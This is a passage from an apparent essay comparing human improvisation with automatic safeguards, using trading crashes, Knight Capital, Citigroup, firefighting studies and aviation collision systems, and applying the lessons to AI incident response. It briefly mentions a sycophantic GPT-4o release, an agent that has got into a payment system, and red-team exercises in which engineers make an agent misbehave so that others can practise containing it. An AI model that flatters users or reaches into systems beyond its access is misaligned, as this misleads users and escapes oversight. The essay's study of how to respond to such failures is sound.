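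The withdrawal was a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes many units fail at once. The regulators pointed out that many firms leaving at once can produce a crisis, even though one firm's departure may hardly affect a market. This also explains why a pause at the exchange could help when pauses at the firms did harm. The exchange stopped buyers and sellers together, then brought them back in an auction. When a firm paused its own system, everyone else went on trading with fewer buyers.

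Few shares traded at the most extreme prices. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level. They could do this because a trade is an entry in a record, and the institutions that keep the record can reverse it.

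But the repair was rough, because people who had sold at a penny got their shares back while people who had sold at half price took the loss. Many traders complained that nobody could see how the exchanges had chosen the 60% cutoff for cancelling trades. These traders had held back during the crash partly because they didn't know which trades would stand, so a rule that officials settle on afterwards can make the next crash worse. In September 2010 the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA introduced a clearer procedure.

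### When the halts become the problem

Regulators concluded from the flash crash that individual shares needed trading pauses too. From June 2010 the exchanges halted a large company's shares for five minutes if their price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. They later replaced this scheme with one that also blocked trades outside a moving band of prices.

Halting one part of a connected market was already a concern. On May 6 the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares to give buyers time to arrive, while other exchanges carried on at full speed. CFTC and SEC staff reported that some people thought the slowdown had sent sell orders to exchanges with even fewer buyers, while others thought it had drawn buyers in.

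August 24, 2015 was a much larger test. After a steep fall in Chinese shares, US markets opened to a rush of selling. In a research note that December, SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds that day. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Some large funds briefly traded more than 30% below their previous close, although the shares they held had fallen far less.

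The halts helped create this gap. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than the shares it holds, trading firms buy the fund and sell the shares, which closes the gap. To do that, they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to sell them. That morning many shares opened late and others were halted, so the firms could do neither with confidence. They offered low prices for the funds or none at all. The funds then fell through their own price limits and were halted too, and some fell again as soon as they reopened. The exchanges later rewrote their rules for reopening.

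In 2010 a single pause covered the whole E-mini market, but in 2015 hundreds of separate pauses started and ended at different times, in securities whose prices depended on each other. AI agents could run into the same difficulty. If a spending limit halts an agent halfway through moving a hospital's appointments from one database to another, the pause may leave neither database usable, and other agents that need the appointments will begin to fail as well.

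People may also change their behaviour because they know a pause is coming. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for fifteen minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early twice in the first four days, the second time less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the market shut.

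Market-wide halts have also had better results. US regulators lowered the thresholds for these halts after the 2010 flash crash did not trigger any. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, they stopped US share trading for fifteen minutes on four days. Each time, trading resumed without the sort of disorder seen in 2010. The pauses could give people time to think, but the news was still bad, and share prices kept falling for much of the month.

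### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its systems began trading out of control, and Knight had no automatic way to stop it. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

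The system was a router, which took customers' orders, divided them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Its fault had built up over nine years:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
- In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled a customer's order, and didn't retest the function.
- In July 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked.

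On the eighth server, the switch now turned on a program that could not detect when it should stop. Between about 8:01 a.m. on August 1 and the market's opening an hour and a half later, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem later that morning.

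When the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight's senior staff saw a problem almost from the start. Large positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raise an alarm or block further orders. It also fell behind when volume was high. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones came from. Knight had no procedure for when its technologists should disconnect a faulty system from the market, and they tried to find the fault while the router kept trading.

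In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

Knight's engineers improvised by going back to the previous version of the code, which made the failure worse. Their guess was reasonable, since Knight had just installed new code, the trouble began on the first day customers used it, and engineers often go back to the previous version when an update causes problems. OpenAI did the same with GPT-4o, and it worked because the earlier model was sound. At Knight, the fault was in the old code, which the new code had kept switched off. The SEC does not say how much of the loss came after the attempted repair.

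Knight's staff had to diagnose the fault correctly to repair the router, but to disconnect it they only needed to see that it was doing something it shouldn't. An automatic stop doesn't require a diagnosis either. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, a check that would have worked even if nobody remembered that Power Peg existed. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of another group's trading strategies.

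The case also counts against relying on trial and error, at least as companies often practise it. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after staff left test data in a system that set prices. It responded by restricting that system and adding a line to a checklist. According to the SEC, it didn't consider whether its controls could stop mistaken orders from other systems. Wildavsky argued that people learn mostly from trials that go wrong. Knight did learn how to prevent the same accident, but this didn't prevent a different one ten months later.

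### Citigroup: 711 warnings and a slow algorithm

Citigroup had more automatic checks than Knight, but a trader could click past many of them. On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader on one of its London desks meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created a $444 billion basket in an order system, according to *All fingers and thumbs* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the $444 billion sale, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the company £27.8 million. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that would sell it in portions over the rest of the day.

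The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* reports that the trader's order produced 711 alerts. A trader could override 646 of these, called soft blocks, but not the other 65, called hard blocks. The system put both kinds in one pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks without scrolling to read the rest.

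A company can say that a person reviewed an order like this, but the review had little value. The trader would have had a much better chance of noticing the mistake if the window had shown the total value of the basket. An automatic limit would have been safer still. The Bank of England noted that Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of an order. Such a block would have stopped the entire basket.

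The trader cancelled the order about fifteen minutes after sending it. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares in European markets. That was 24 times what the trader had intended to sell, but less than 1% of what the algorithm had received.

A human response prevented most of the possible harm, and it took no improvisation because the trader only had to cancel an order. The response came in time largely because the algorithm was slow. If the algorithm had been built to finish in fifteen minutes, a response at the same speed would have been too late.

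### How far the evidence reaches

These post-mortems contain few examples of successful improvisation, but they may make people look worse at it than they are. Regulators investigate the failures that people did not stop in time, so the records leave out both the problems people foresaw and prevented and the ones they stopped quickly. The post-mortems therefore can't show whether people are better at anticipating problems or responding to them.

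Knight's staff also had little chance to show what they could do, because they had a slow screen, an account that mixed positions from several sources, and no clear rule about when to disconnect. People with good instruments and practice at emergencies might have found the fault in ten minutes. The case does show that leaving experienced technical staff to deal with a problem isn't enough to make them improvise well.

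Most of these failures weren't novel either. A second technician checking the servers could have prevented Knight's loss, and the Citigroup trader's typing error was a familiar kind of mistake. The flash crash is a better example of a novel failure, because it arose from a combination of algorithms that nobody seems to have tested together, but the exchange had already prepared for a sudden fall in prices. These cases therefore barely test the response-first proposal on novel failures, which are the most important to its case.

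The post-mortems are more informative about speed. If people can't diagnose a familiar kind of fault before it does most of its damage, they are unlikely to diagnose an unfamiliar one any faster. This applies to any AI system that acts at the speed of trading software, but much less to one whose failures take days to develop, such as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

The automatic defences in these cases were all fixed rules, so the cases can't show whether people improvise better than a modern AI system would. No regulator seems to have published a comparable reconstruction of a crash in 2025 or 2026, although regulators have become concerned enough about AI agents that the Bank of England has made proposals about their use in trading.

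A fixed rule can still make human response far more useful by giving people time. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for every minute the router stayed connected, so if staff had correctly diagnosed the fault after ten minutes, the firm would already have lost roughly $100 million. If a limit had disconnected the router in the first minute, staff could have spent the rest of the day looking for the fault, even guessing wrong several times, without sending another mistaken order.

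## How do incident commanders handle events nobody planned for?

Firefighting is a fairer test of human improvisation than trading is. If people respond well to new kinds of failure anywhere, they should do so at a fire, because fire officers train for emergencies, can usually see at least part of the problem, and know who is in charge. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, had no agreed structure for a crisis.

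### A structure that grows with the fire

US fire departments use the incident command system to organise their response. It was designed for wildfires, according to Firehouse's *Introduction to Incident Management System*. Urban fire services adopted it in the 1980s, and other agencies later used it for hurricanes and other disasters.

One person, the incident commander, is responsible for the entire response. Under the commander, someone runs operations, which means directing the crews, and others handle planning, logistics and finance. These roles have the same names and duties everywhere, so an officer from another town can take one over without a long explanation.

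As Barton, Sutcliffe and colleagues explain in *Performing Under Uncertainty*, the commander at a small wildfire does all of these jobs. As the fire grows, the commander hands jobs to other people and adds layers, so that crew bosses report to division supervisors, who report to the head of operations. When the fire shrinks, the commander sends people home and takes the jobs back.

The system also limits how many people anyone supervises, usually to between three and seven. If 25 crews all reported directly to the commander, she would have to keep up with 25 conversations, but if five sector leaders each supervised five crews, she would have only five. London Fire Brigade tells its commanders that they are responsible for the outcome but can't make every decision or supervise every detail.

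All this sounds rigid. Organisation theorists have long thought that ranks, rules and standard roles make an organisation efficient in stable conditions and clumsy in changing ones. Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied a fire department that had all three and still adapted quickly. They described several ways in which its officers kept the structure flexible:

- The first officer to arrive took command, and officers added roles only as the work required them.
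- People switched roles during an incident. A captain might start as commander, hand over to a more senior officer, and then lead a sector.
- Authority moved to expertise. Whoever knew most about a problem could in practice decide what to do about it, while formal command stayed where it was.
- Officers reset the structure when an approach was failing. They pulled people back, reorganised and started again.

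The department also let firefighters improvise within limits. They could use a tool in an unusual way, depart from a rule that didn't fit, or rearrange a routine, as long as they served the commander's aims and didn't endanger anyone else. The limits matter because crews affect each other. For example, a crew that opens a roof without telling anybody may draw the fire towards another crew inside. Officers therefore worked hard to keep everyone up to date on the fire.

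Bigley and Roberts explained how one department stayed flexible, but they didn't compare its results with those of departments that worked differently. Authority also doesn't always move so smoothly. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a factory fire at which the commander didn't know about a much larger wing behind the part he could see. A captain on the roof reported that the fire there was getting out of hand. The two had rarely worked together, and the captain felt that the commander wasn't taking the report seriously, so he climbed down and repeated it face to face.

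### What experienced commanders recognise

Klein and his colleagues studied how commanders choose what to do when they have only seconds. They interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They then divided each account into decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. The officers mostly considered only one option. The researchers had expected them to compare two at a time, and thought even this was a radical idea, because textbook decision-makers compare many.

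Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. A commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and recognises the situation as a familiar type. The commander associates that type with a usual course of action and some expectations about what will happen next. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action. If it seems to work, they do it, and if not, they adjust it or move on to the next option. They take the first workable option rather than looking for the best one.

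The counts below separate one unusual incident, a fire at an oil pumping station, from the others:

| How the officer decided | Pumping station | Other incidents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised something familiar | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Recognition therefore accounts for 81% of the decisions, even though the researchers had asked for challenging or unusual incidents. Much of what looks like improvisation at a fire may be an expert quickly applying a familiar response.

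Recognition also helps commanders notice surprises. An officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the fire did not match the pattern he knew. Like an automatic pause, his order did not depend on a diagnosis, but it is not obvious that a simple limit on heat or noise would have triggered it.

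In another case, a commander came up with a new method in less than a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastened from the front, and turning her over would have been dangerous. A second standard device had the same problem, and he couldn't think of a simple way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can go on from behind.

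The belt was a clever choice, but it failed because its makers had designed it for sturdy firefighters in thick coats. The woman slipped through it and fell, and another crew that had raised a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could have used a plain rope. He had improvised by giving familiar equipment a new use that nobody had tested.

The pumping station fire was much less like anything the officers knew. In midwinter, with a wind chill of −40°F, an oil tank ruptured and produced a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The site had no water and very little foam, and pipes from the complex ran under the nearby town. Recognition accounted for 87% of decisions at the other incidents but only 45% here. Klein and colleagues describe the officers, though experienced, as reduced to the level of novices, and the commander said, "Our heads were like stone." The officers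 argued fiercely about the few actions they took, made no progress for two days, and spent the third day planning.

The fire took a week to contain, and Klein and colleagues give much of the credit to consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do. So the officers mostly solved the problem by finding people who had faced it before. This is one incident, and novelty wasn't its only difficulty. Six small-town departments had to work together with no clear commander at first, and the masks firefighters wore against the cold made it hard to tell who was who. Still, it is the closest thing in the study to a truly novel fire, and experienced people improvised worse there than in any other incident studied.

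The study has other limits. Officers described their thoughts from memory, sometimes years later. The researchers inferred many of the decision points and sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves. They didn't formally check whether different coders would classify a decision the same way, and they didn't assess whether the decisions were right.

In chess, a computer can score the quality of every move. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared 20 grandmasters in standard games, with about three minutes per move, and in blitz games, with about 7.5 seconds. In blitz, the average loss per move from inferior choices nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn, and 18 of the 20 players did worse. If expertise were mostly fast recognition, the time limit should have mattered little.

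Vidulich and Tsang also describe an experiment by Moxley and colleagues, who asked players to think aloud about chess positions. Strong players ended up choosing the first move they mentioned in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of difficult ones. Chess has fixed rules and a fully visible board, so these percentages don't transfer to fires. The results do suggest that experts need time to think when the familiar answer isn't good enough, and emergencies often don't give them that time.

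This makes it harder to expect AI engineers to respond like fire commanders. Klein's officers had seen hundreds of house fires, and houses burn in much the same way from one decade to the next. An engineer who has handled a dozen serious incidents with AI agents has far fewer past cases to draw on, and the next model may fail in different ways.

### From assessment straight to action

Official guidance for UK fire commanders described a sequence of assessing the situation, making a plan and carrying it out. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) compared this with first-person video from real incidents. They had the footage coded independently and also used it to help the commanders recall their decisions, so they relied less on memory than Klein had. The commanders departed markedly from the official sequence, often going straight from assessing to acting without an explicit plan.

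That is what Klein's model predicts, and it may be the right thing to do at a familiar fire. But a commander who has misread the fire and says nothing gives the crew no chance to object. The NFCC, the UK's council of fire chiefs, now recommends a "decision control" process, in which commanders briefly ask themselves why they are about to act, what they expect to happen, and whether the benefit justifies the risk. According to Cardiff University's *Improving decision making in the emergency services*, the video research helped bring about this change in national guidance.

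Cohen-Hatton and Honey tested the questions in virtual incidents, in re-creations on a training ground and in a live fire. Commanders who had practised the questions were more likely than those with standard training to make explicit plans and to think about what would happen next. So people can learn to anticipate a little during a response, and it takes only a few seconds.

The evidence on when commanders depart from procedure is more troubling. UK rules allow them to do so in certain conditions, such as when it could save a life. In *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021) gave 43 commanders two simulated incidents. The rules allowed a departure in the first, where five children had fallen down a sinkhole in a remote place, but not in the second, a contained fire in a high-rise flat with nobody in immediate danger.

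Ten commanders departed from procedure at the sinkhole, and 23 did so at the flat. Only five did what the guidance intended at both. Butler and colleagues suspect that stress kept more commanders to procedure at the sinkhole. A blood test of immune function indicated more stress there, and laboratory studies have found that people under stress fall back on rules.

Familiarity may also explain the result. At the flat, one departure from procedure was to send in a crew without the second crew that should protect it, a shortcut in a job the commanders knew well. At the sinkhole, one departure was to lower a firefighter on equipment that couldn't bring them back up. Commanders may depart from procedure most readily when they know which steps they can usually skip. If so, they improvise least in the unfamiliar situations where the response-first proposal most depends on improvisation.

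More experienced commanders improvised more often, but they were not clearly better at choosing when to do so. At the sinkhole, five of the 11 senior commanders departed from procedure, compared with five of the 32 in the middle rank. At the flat, eight of the 11 did, compared with 15 of the 32. These groups are small, and Butler and colleagues compared choices with the guidance, not with how many people would have lived, so some of those who waited for specialists at the sinkhole may have been right.

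### New York in 2001 and Mann Gulch in 1949

New York City had planned to manage disasters from its emergency operations centre in 7 World Trade Center. On September 11, 2001, staff evacuated the centre in the morning, and the building collapsed in the late afternoon. The staff worked from temporary quarters and within days had built a new centre at Pier 92, a ship terminal on the Hudson River, where they coordinated the response for months.

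Kendra and Wachtendorf studied the rebuilding and treat it as a model of resilience. The staff had lost their building and equipment, but they still knew which agencies had to sit near each other, what each one needed, and whom to call for computers and maps. They largely reproduced the old centre. The pier was available partly because the city had reserved it for a September 12 exercise in handing out medicine after a biological attack.

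The city had anticipated the wrong disaster, but its preparations were still useful. This fits both Wildavsky's case for general resources and Epstein's opinion that preparing for particular accidents has wider value. But the staff had days to rebuild, while people had only minutes on the morning of the attack. Wolbers, Boersma and Groenewegen (2018) note in *Introducing a Fragmentation Perspective on Coordination in Crisis Management* that the police and fire departments held different views that morning of the danger that the towers would collapse.

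The firefighters at Mann Gulch in Montana had even less time. On August 5, 1949, 15 smokejumpers parachuted in to fight what they expected to be an ordinary wildfire, and a fire guard joined them on the ground. The fire crossed the gulch below them and came up the slope through dry grass faster than they could run. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, told them to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in the grass in front of him, stepped into the patch it had burned, and called the others to join him, but nobody did. Dodge lay in the ashes and survived as the main fire passed around him. Two others reached safety over the ridge, and 13 men died.

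Dodge's escape fire is perhaps the purest improvisation in this literature. He came up with it while running from a wildfire, and it worked. People on the plains had used the technique before, but Dodge said he had never heard of it.

In his 1993 analysis, Karl Weick asked why the crew didn't follow. The men hardly knew Dodge or each other as a team. They had expected to have the fire under control by the next morning, and they kept acting on this belief after the evidence showed otherwise. When Dodge ordered them to drop their tools, they understood that they were no longer fighting a fire, but not what they were doing instead. Then he lit another fire in front of them, which would have made no sense to anyone who didn't already understand the idea. Weick thinks the crew stopped being an organisation at about this point and became individuals running for their lives.

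Weick worked from a published reconstruction, and nobody can know what most of the men were thinking. Still, the case shows that inventing the right response may not be enough. Dodge also needed 15 other people to understand his plan in a few seconds over the noise of a fire. If they had practised escape fires, his shout would probably have been enough.

The staff in New York could explain their actions to each other, and most of what they were rebuilding was already familiar. An engineer who improvises during an AI failure may be closer to Dodge's position. If she cuts off a company's payment system because an agent has got into it, colleagues who don't know about the agent will think she is causing the outage, and one of them may switch the system back on.

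### How much the success stories prove

Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) evaluated the incident command system using the experience of US urban search-and-rescue teams in nine disasters. They concluded that it works best when the people using it already form a community, when the demands are routine for them, and when few new groups and ways of working appear during the disaster. A large house fire is more likely to meet these conditions than a catastrophe is. If Buck and colleagues are right, incident command, the best-known structure for organised improvisation, is most reliable for situational surprises and least reliable for fundamental ones.

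Flexible roles depend on shared knowledge. Wolbers and colleagues point out that firefighters can switch roles, as Bigley and Roberts described, because they know each other's jobs and expect the work to go in a certain order. Separate organisations often lack this knowledge. Wolbers and colleagues observed 40 Dutch emergency exercises over four years and held 56 interviews. Police, fire and medical officers coped by working around procedures, delegating tasks, and leaving each service to its own speciality.

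Wolbers and colleagues argue that this can be an effective way to coordinate when there is no time to agree on everything. But it leaves separate pockets of control and people who interpret the situation differently. A serious AI failure might involve the model's developer, the company that deployed it, and a cloud provider, none of which have trained together. Their response would probably resemble the Dutch exercises more than the work of a single fire department.

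It is hard to say how often improvisation succeeds, partly because people hide it. Macpherson, Breslin and Akinci (2021), in *Organizational Learning From Hidden Improvisation*, interviewed 59 firefighters in a large UK fire service and identified 34 events at which firefighters had improvised. They were mostly trying to save lives, but they usually had to break a standard procedure to do it, and they feared punishment. Crews kept most improvisations to themselves. Managers tended to review them only if they were frequent, large, or linked to other breaches of procedure.

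A fire service can't learn from a trial it never hears about, which weakens Wildavsky's case for trial and error. Macpherson and colleagues found that when firefighters trusted their middle managers, those managers could pass the lessons on to senior staff. An AI company that wants engineers to improvise would need similar trust. If it disciplines everyone who departs from the written procedure, staff will soon stop recording departures, and the company won't know how they actually deal with failures.

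The stories that reach the public are probably not typical. People still talk about Dodge's escape fire because it saved him. If he had died in it, perhaps nobody would have worked out what he had been trying to do. Records of larger emergencies are thin too. *A retrospective observational study of medical incident command and decision-making*, which examines the 2011 Oslo bombing, notes that accounts of such incidents don't usually describe the commanders' decisions in detail. *Leading through Crisis*, a systematic review of how institutional decision-makers act in emergencies, included only nine studies.

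Some statistical evidence comes from Barton and colleagues, who surveyed US wildland firefighters by telephone about their most recent fire. Crews performed better when they actively looked for things that didn't fit and when their leaders kept asking for other views of the situation. This is plausible, and it matches the case of the officer who left the house before its floor collapsed. But the survey relied on memory, and people whose fire went well may remember having been more alert than they were.

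These studies show that experienced people can improvise, sometimes superbly, but they can't establish that people are better at responding to novel failures than at predicting them. None of the studies compares the outcomes of improvising and following a plan in the same emergency, and none tests how well commanders could have predicted the same surprises.

### Practising for surprise

The cases suggest that improvisers draw on a repertoire of existing tools and methods. The commander at the overpass used a ladder belt, and New York's staff copied the centre they had lost. Much of this repertoire exists because somebody once anticipated a problem. The designer of the belt, for example, foresaw that firefighters might fall off ladders. The rest comes from experience of earlier emergencies. Improvisation therefore depends heavily on earlier anticipation, though not on anyone having anticipated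 the particular event. Dodge is an exception, but his crew had nothing in their own repertoire that would have helped them follow him.

Training can add to the repertoire. Mendonça and Fiedrich studied how jazz musicians learn to improvise, so that they could apply the same methods to emergency management. *Surprise is inevitable* (Alderson, Darken and colleagues, 2022) summarises their work. Musicians repeat other people's solos, practise at different tempos, learn to read each other's cues, and rehearse "saves", which are ways to recover from mistakes. On this view, emergency staff need to know when to improvise as well as how, and must be able to work out what is happening and explain it to decision-makers. An AI company could usefully rehearse what to do when the first repair makes things worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

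Ordinary emergency training often leaves these skills out. *Prehospital major incident management*, a study based on interviews with ambulance and medical staff, found that training hadn't prepared commanders for the complexity of real major incidents. Commanders often made life-or-death decisions on their own ("We had no one to ask," one said) and felt lonely and exposed.

Alderson and colleagues want infrastructure managers to practise being surprised, and they compare several ways to do it. A computer model is cheap, but it can contain only what its maker has imagined. Games and simulations add other people, who do unexpected things. Full-scale exercises are more realistic but cost more. In one US programme, the military cuts the power to its own bases without warning to see what stops working. Alderson and colleagues propose a detailed fictional island, with its own power, water, port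 and army base, so that managers can experience a disaster without revealing the weaknesses of a real site.

Fundamental surprise is much harder to stage. According to Alderson and colleagues, little besides real events has produced it so far. A game can overturn players' beliefs only if the event seems impossible beforehand and plausible afterwards. If flying pink elephants appear, for example, players will stop taking the game seriously. A surprise also works only once on each player, who will recognise it the next time. Researchers can't easily plan an experiment around an event that nobody is supposed to expect, so they mostly rely on stories that people tell afterwards.

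*Surprise is inevitable* is a research agenda and has no results from the island yet, but it cites a few relevant experiments. In one, people who had general training in managing escalating situations as well as the usual emergency training showed more growth and understanding than people who had only the usual training. In another, teams worked through naval command scenarios, and then the experimenters changed what information was available. Teams trained in shared leadership adapted best, but they didn't perform best overall. An organisation that prepares for surprise may therefore have to accept somewhat worse results on ordinary days.

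An AI company could run exercises of this kind fairly cheaply. One group of engineers could make an agent misbehave in a test copy of the company's systems, while another group tries to contain it without knowing what is wrong. The first group's work would be anticipation, because it would have to keep thinking of failures that the second group hadn't met. If the company moved all its people into response, nobody would be left to write the exercises.

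## When do automatic systems handle emergencies better than people?

The fire commanders Klein studied had no automatic system doing the same job, so their record can't show whether a machine would have done better. Pilots can be compared with machines, because many aircraft have automatic systems that also respond to emergencies, and flight recorders capture what both did. These systems follow fixed rules and are much simpler than the AI of 2026, but it is fairly clear when they outperform pilots and when they endanger them.

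Three conditions explain most of the results: whether the designers had foreseen this kind of emergency and built a response to it, how much time there was, and whether the sensor readings were correct.

| Emergency | Foreseen, with a response built in? | Time available | Sensor readings | Who or what did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two jets on a collision course, Überlingen, 2002 | Yes | 36 seconds | Correct | Machine |
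| F-16 fighters about to hit the ground | Yes | Seconds at most | Correct | Machine |
| Loss of cabin pressure, Colorado, 2025 | Yes | Minutes at most without oxygen | Correct | Machine coped, and the pilots might have too |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | No | 6 to 11 minutes | Wrong | Machine caused the emergency |
| Qantas flight 72, 2008 | Only in part | Seconds | Wrong | People |
| Qantas flight 32, 2010 | Only in part | Nearly two hours | Mostly correct | People |
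| United flight 232, 1989 | No | 44 minutes | Correct | People |
| Air France flight 447, 2009 | Yes, by handing control to the pilots | Over 4 minutes | Wrong for under a minute | Neither |

Eight famous cases can't prove a rule, and it is easy to find conditions that fit once the outcomes are known. The conditions at least make sense, though. A machine can respond in a fraction of a second, but only in a way that someone has written beforehand, and it will respond just as quickly to a false reading from a broken sensor.

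### Two instructions over Lake Constance

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains how it works. Each aircraft's unit exchanges radio signals with the other's and calculates when the two aircraft will be closest. At high altitude, it alerts the pilots to the traffic about 48 seconds before that moment. At 35 seconds, it instructs them to climb or descend, coordinating with the other unit so that the aircraft move in opposite directions. The pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

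The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and gave his own instruction seven seconds before TCAS issued its instructions.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing's pilot obeys |
| 29 | The controller, who doesn't know about the TCAS instructions, tells the Tupolev again to descend |
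| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, the copilot pointed out that TCAS "says 'climb'". His commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot said it again five seconds before the collision.

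According to the FAA, the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet and pass below the Boeing, and *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, concluded that this would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

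Somebody therefore had to decide in advance which instruction took priority. There were good reasons to choose TCAS, because it coordinated both aircraft, while the controller could speak to only one crew at a time and his radar picture updated every 12 seconds. He also told the Tupolev's crew to look for traffic on their right when the Boeing was on their left. In the official summary that the FAA quotes, investigators warned that if pilots stopped to check with a controller, the remaining time "could be too short for an avoidance manoeuvre".

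Each crew did what its own organisation had taught it. The Tupolev crew's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which readers could easily take to mean that the controller came first. The cargo airline had trained its pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller disagreed.

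In March 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, adopted stronger rules, effective that November, stressing that pilots should follow a TCAS instruction and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Engineers had designed TCAS on the assumption that pilots would not fly against its instructions, so they also changed the system. A version published in 2008 could reverse its instructions in more situations, including some in which both aircraft were climbing or descending together.

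The Überlingen collision wasn't a fundamental surprise either. In January 2001, two Japan Air Lines jets nearly collided after a controller told one to descend and its TCAS instructed it to climb. Japanese investigators recommended that crews always follow TCAS, but their letter came out a few weeks after Überlingen.

An earlier warning would probably have made TCAS unnecessary that night. Zurich's radar system normally showed a visual alert when aircraft were getting too close. The BFU calculated that the alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, leaving the controller plenty of time. Technicians had disabled it for planned maintenance, and nobody had told him. He was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, a practice Zurich's managers had allowed for years. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on radar and tried to phone Zurich, but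 got no answer. A person with a good warning could have handled this emergency well with two and a half minutes left, but not reliably with 40 seconds left.

### Pulling up from the ground

TCAS leaves the flying to the pilot, who may be unable to respond. Fighter pilots can faint when a hard turn drains blood from the brain, become disoriented, or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths.

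The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, takes over the controls when a crash is imminent. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the software continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. To avoid a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up at five times the force of gravity. When a student fainted in an F-16 during a high-speed turn, the system started the recovery, and the student woke up in time to pull up harder.

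Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, which may be an older figure. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch repeated the higher figures in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which reports on Israel's plan to install the system. The trade magazine Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will start fitting the system to its fighters.

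The organisations that built the system also did the counting, and some of the pilots might have recovered unaided, though this is hard to believe of a student who was unconscious and heading for the ground. The laboratory thinks the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. If that estimate and the 75% figure are both right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

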